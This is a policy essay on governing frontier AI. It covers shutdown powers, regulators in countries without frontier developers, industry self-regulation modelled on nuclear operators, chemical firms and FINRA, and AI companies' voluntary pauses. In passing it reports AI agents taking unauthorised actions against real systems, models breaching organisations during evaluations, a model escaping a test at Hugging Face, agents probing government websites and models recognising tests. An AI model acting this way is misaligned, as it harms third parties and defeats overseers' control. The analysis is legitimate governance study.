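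The FRONTIER Act has more detailed protections. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company might therefore wait 40 days for judicial review. That could be a problem if courts treat releasing a model as speech, because First Amendment cases on licensing require prompt review.

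National borders limit enforcement. An American company can obey an order by switching off its servers in other countries, but a foreign developer has less reason to comply. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate abroad only where applicable law allows, and nobody can shut down model weights that other people have already downloaded. Even a limited order can have wider effects than officials intended. The June controls on foreigners' access led Anthropic to cut off everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's protections. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month. Officials could coerce Anthropic quickly because it controlled access to the models and did business in the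 United States.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments lack even that leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Each has to regulate models from "companies it cannot license or tax". The paper covers laws, official guidance, strategies and proposals as they stood on 30 July 2026, and records individual provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents.

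Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

Almost every body that evaluated models also lacked the power to act on what it found. About four in five of the responsible agencies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and incident reports mostly went through channels built for other purposes, such as supervising financial firms. Those channels usually reach the company that uses a model, not the developer that trained it. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover how a system is used as what it can do, so officials often cannot enforce them until harm has occurred.

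The stronger laws also have some gaps in detection. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act by Gomez and others, which found that neither law requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Near misses seem to be common when somebody looks for them. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. A regulator that received reports of near misses could intervene before one of these actions caused serious damage.

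Schwab and colleagues' paper is a draft, and counting provisions has limits. One well-enforced clause may matter more than a dozen good ones that nobody applies, and guidance can affect a company that wants government contracts. The survey still shows that many governments have a way to learn about AI risks but no way to make a developer respond. Schwab and colleagues also cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give regulators full documentation only where the law requires it. If so, strict European documentation rules would do little for users elsewhere. European rules that required changes to the model itself would be more likely to spread, because keeping a separate version for each market is expensive.

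### Build capacity first, or impose rules now

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think governments should build the ability to regulate before they impose demanding rules. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody knows what the technology will look like. Early rules may therefore address the wrong danger, and they tend to stay in place after their flaws become clear. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

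In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should start recruiting experts, setting up secure tests and designing flexible legal powers now, because this work takes years. They would put almost no limit on spending for it. The first steps they list are reporting duties, powers to gather information, secure channels for disclosures and protection for whistleblowers, which they argue would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow the companies down. With so much at stake, they think a measure could be justified even if it had a 95% chance of being useless. They also warn that an unprepared government might regulate in a panic and harm the industry without protecting the public.

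This is a good argument for improving an agency's expertise before adding to its powers. An agency that can't tell whether a model is dangerous will use a shutdown power poorly, even if large fines back it up. Better information also makes violations easier to detect, and Nagin's work suggests that this deters people more than harsher penalties do. But experts can't be trained quickly, even with more money, and many already work for the developers. The federal government also hasn't followed the advice on spending, and its civilian testing centre has only a small budget.

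Supporters of immediate rules reply that by the time a government feels ready, the danger may already have arrived. Winter and Bullock accept part of this in their essay, published in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. They write that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks to the public are appearing. They don't give a test for recognising that moment, so a government could keep preparing after it should have acted.

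Legislation also adds delays. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules and existing large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress waited until after a disaster to pass the act, those periods would start only then.

The two approaches conflict less over emergency powers than over detailed safety rules. Until officials use a power to stop a model, it costs the developer little beyond the expense of keeping a shutdown system ready. Congress could grant that power now, with an expiry date and court review, and leave most technical requirements until an agency understood what to require. Even the milder steps need some coercion, because a company with something to hide is the least likely to report it voluntarily. The agency could also run shutdown drills with developers and their largest customers, but would need legal authority to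 make a reluctant company take part.

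## Industry self-regulation backed by the state: nuclear operators, securities brokers and AI companies

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, although no law requires it. This is the best-known success of self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules, with or without state backing. Self-regulation appeals to governments that can't hire enough experts, and several plans for AI now rely on it. The chemical industry tried something similar with much worse results, and the main difference seems to be what happened to companies that ignored the rules.

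### How nuclear operators came to police one another

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened at one company's plant but harmed every nuclear operator. American public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article that recommends the nuclear model to AI companies. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards as well as obey the government's. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

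The main study of what followed is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. Before the accident, operators had taken little interest in each other's plants. Afterwards they understood that the worst-run plant in the country could put them all out of business, hence the book's title.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO after the 2010 spill to see whether oil companies could copy it. INPO then visited each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing the report. INPO shared useful lessons with every operator without naming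 the plant.

Each plant got a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out everyone's grades. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The operators' mutual insurance company also looked at the grades and charged badly run plants more. No operator ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, or risk losing its cover.

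INPO could also afford good inspectors. It matched the industry's salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times what the federal government now spends on its civilian AI testing centre.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly this system could work. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, a confidential history of the case. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

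In December 1984, INPO's inspectors had found that the plant's performance was declining and had told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again because the managers were so defensive, and went to Philadelphia to see him. The NRC also criticised the company's management. In October 1986 INPO inspected the plant again and raised the grade to 4.

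On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Witnesses in the company's investigation said that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some time. They also described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The National Commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but INPO's president, Pate, gave INPO less credit. His letter traces the order to six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. They told the managers what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's chairman also attributed the order to the operators' inattention and the managers' failure to correct it.

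INPO had more influence over what happened next. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and proposed a recovery plan that kept its senior managers in place. At the chief executive's request, INPO had set up a panel of executives from other companies, and the panel objected that headquarters was at fault. In his letter Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and he asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin passed it to the NRC on 29 January. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. That September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) confirmed that its fine on the company was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

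INPO had therefore diagnosed the problem 27 months before the shutdown, but private grades and visits to the chief executive did not fix it. Neither did the insurer's access to INPO's reports on the company, which it had required since 1984. INPO's inspectors also seem to have missed the worst behaviour, probably because operators stayed awake when visitors were present. AI testers have the same difficulty with models that recognise a test. The evidence that led to the shutdown came from people who were at the plant on ordinary nights, and only the NRC could act on it.

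### Why the operators complied

People in the industry tend to credit chief executives for INPO's success. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes it to their involvement and to tough private reviews, and plays down federal authority and fines. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave a longer list of reasons, including grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates. Confidentiality probably makes plant managers more candid, as it does airline pilots.

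Philadelphia Electric's chief executive received all that attention for more than two years and remained defensive. His company changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed the Peach Bottom plant and could decide when it reopened. Peer pressure may be enough for most operators, who already want a good grade, but Peach Bottom suggests that the worst ones need stronger pressure.

INPO's effect on safety is also hard to measure. Plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns in later decades, and workers received much less radiation. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and there were no American reactors outside INPO for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

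### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that Americans blamed the whole industry. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observed that such codes appear only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. In 1989 the main American chemical trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than a hundred management practices.

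The programme required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, found that the programme suffered from a collective action problem, in which each company could benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

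King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry each year, and gave bad scores to plants that emitted more. They then averaged the scores of each company's plants and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

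Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990 than before, but the faster progress came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a smokescreen, because a company with a poor record could point to the code and outsiders couldn't tell it from one that had really changed.

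The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that membership brought no benefit. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test used little data, because it depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

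A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the problem that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. It used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being measured. For example, if local politicians press a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has more reason to join, but the pressure does not directly change its plant in Louisiana. The study could then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution for a given number of employees. In some versions of the calculation, it raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress.

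Both studies cover the years before 2002, when the programme began to require outside certification, so their results are evidence against a code without checks or penalties rather than against the present programme. Nick Basta later praised the programme's compulsory auditing in a chemical industry magazine.

King and Lenox also explain why the nuclear programme did better. There were fewer operators, and regulation meant that they hardly competed for customers, so an operator that spent more on safety could not lose business to another. INPO also had the NRC behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Chemical companies competed with one another, and antitrust law limited how far their association could punish a rival. The most capable AI developers are as few as the nuclear operators, but they compete much harder than most chemical companies.

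### The enforcement pyramid

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite turned this relationship between persuasion and force into a general theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the wide base, where the regulator uses persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion succeeds because everyone knows harsher measures can follow, so a regulator with strong powers rarely needs to use them.

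The argument depends on a long relationship between the company and the regulator. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping a safety check, and there is a 50% chance that the regulator will find out. If the regulator finds out, it will stop trusting the company and supervise it closely for five years, which will cost the company $8 million a year. The expected cost of skipping the check is half of $40 million, or $20 million, so the company does the check. But a company that thinks the next year will decide who wins the market may count only the first year's $8 million. It then expects to lose only $4 million, so it skips the check. AI developers who believe they are close to a decisive breakthrough may reason this way, and persuasion would work poorly on them.

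The penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as those at the top. A regulator that can only write letters or close a company down will mostly write letters, because closure is too drastic for ordinary violations and everyone knows it. Even the NRC, which has a full range of penalties, has hesitated to order a shutdown. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, a digest of a press investigation, recounts that in 2001 the agency's inspectors prepared an emergency order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Senior officials held it back, partly to protect the plant's finances. The next February, workers found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

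Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, objected in 2008 that climbing the enforcement pyramid step by step may be too slow when the possible harm is catastrophic. The objection is serious for AI. An agency can start with advice when a developer files a poor report, but it must be able to go straight to a shutdown order if an AI agent is attacking other companies' computers.

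### A FINRA for AI

Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public in the United States must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator funded by the industry. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules. FINRA therefore covers several levels of the pyramid itself, which INPO never could, and the SEC stands above it. Both regulators still missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the largest in history, although his firm was a FINRA member.

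On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that three days later Bloomberg described a plan for the same kind of body, then under White House review. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. They would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, taking part would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States, which would make the scheme a form of licensing.

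The article's three authors, two of them former senior AI officials at American government agencies, think the FINRA model could work but that its design will decide whether anyone trusts it. They worry about who pays. Critics fear that FINRA's board will drift towards the industry's priorities, even though its public governors outnumber those from the industry. The risk would be greater for AI because there are so few companies. An organisation funded equally by 26 nuclear operators gets less than 4% of its budget from each and can survive offending one of them, whereas one funded equally by five AI developers would get 20% from each.

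They also want guaranteed access to the models, because otherwise a developer may not invite back an evaluator that asks awkward questions. The body would hold far more sensitive information than FINRA does, and its early access to every company's models would make it a prime target for foreign spies. If the intelligence agencies took it over to protect it, the public and America's allies would trust it less. It would also struggle to hire testers, and there is no established science for measuring a model that keeps changing after its test.

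Their main recommendation is to separate three jobs from the start: providing shared testing equipment, defining "safe" and "tested", and running the evaluations. AI companies could pay for the equipment, but none of their money should go to the people who write the definitions. This would prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would also require a large neutral source of money.

The law would also limit such a body's power. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power without supervision. A private AI regulator that could block a model would need a public agency above it with enough expertise to review its decisions, so the government could hire fewer experts but would still need some.

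### Legal protection for certified developers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House, proposes rewarding developers that submit to private regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would have a government commission license several competing private regulators. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

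Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to setting safety standards for AI, because judges and juries with no special knowledge would decide what counts as reasonable care, one unusual case at a time. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose suppliers are not normally liable for what criminals do with them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI model may write the whole attack, while a telephone company does not help to plan a fraud.

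Competition between private regulators could lead developers to pick the most lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, a step he calls a "blunt instrument". Every developer that regulator had certified would lose its protection at once, so careful developers would avoid a regulator known to be lax. The threat is credible if there are many developers and regulators. But if three of the five leading companies had chosen the same regulator, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and a commission might hesitate, much as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

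The reward is also worth only as much to a developer as the lawsuits it expects to avoid. If a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost $20 million a year and certification costs $30 million, it will not seek certification. Ball suggests that legislators could weaken the protection for very large harms, such as those above $500 million, but that would make certification even less attractive. His plan leaves developers liable for what their own models do inside the company. If a model escapes during a test and harms someone, as happened at Hugging Face in 2026, the victim could still sue.

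California has since enacted two laws on private examiners. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, closely resembled Ball's plan. The state attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The original version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. A public register makes it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it gives developers no reason to hire good ones. Illinois's new law gives them a reason by making audits compulsory. A legal defence also gives them one, but at the expense of people who might otherwise have won compensation.

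### AI companies' promises to stop

AI companies had already promised to restrain themselves without state backing. Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate protections, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the same collective action problem, since a company that stops alone loses ground, and the danger remains if a less careful rival carries on. But rivals are usually close behind, so a promise with this exception covers few of the situations in which a pause would put the company at a disadvantage.

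Within six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI also stopped other training and testing of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

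One can read this record as evidence that the companies do stop themselves. No official ordered any of these pauses. Idle chips and delayed products are expensive, and both companies were in a close race. Anthropic paused some of its work even though it had withdrawn its general promise to pause. The shelved release is the strongest example, because OpenAI gave up a product based on its own tests, before the public had used it.

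The other reading is that AI companies pause only after something has gone wrong, and on their own terms. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's pause followed its admission in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. The Press Trust of India ties OpenAI's September pause to a model's escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press ties it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The pauses were also partial and short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run.

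The second reading fits the pauses better, though it doesn't fully explain the shelved release, which followed a bad test result as well as a series of incidents. Outsiders also see only the decisions that companies announce or journalists uncover. If a developer got an equally bad result and released the model anyway, outsiders might not know, so the known cases may make the companies look more careful than they are.

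Live Science's article argues that AI companies are now hostages of one another, as the nuclear operators were, and mentions Elon Musk's suggestion that rivals review advanced models before release. It also accepts that such reviews could become a cartel or a public relations exercise without transparency and public authority behind them. Unlike an engineer from another nuclear plant, a reviewer from a rival AI company would have a commercial reason to delay a competitor's model.

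The most important difference from Peach Bottom is that OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own conditions for resuming work and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The NRC refused to let Philadelphia Electric reopen its plant on the strength of a plan that blamed the operators. The plant stayed shut for about two years, until the company had replaced its leaders and retrained its staff. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord will have no power to keep a training run stopped.
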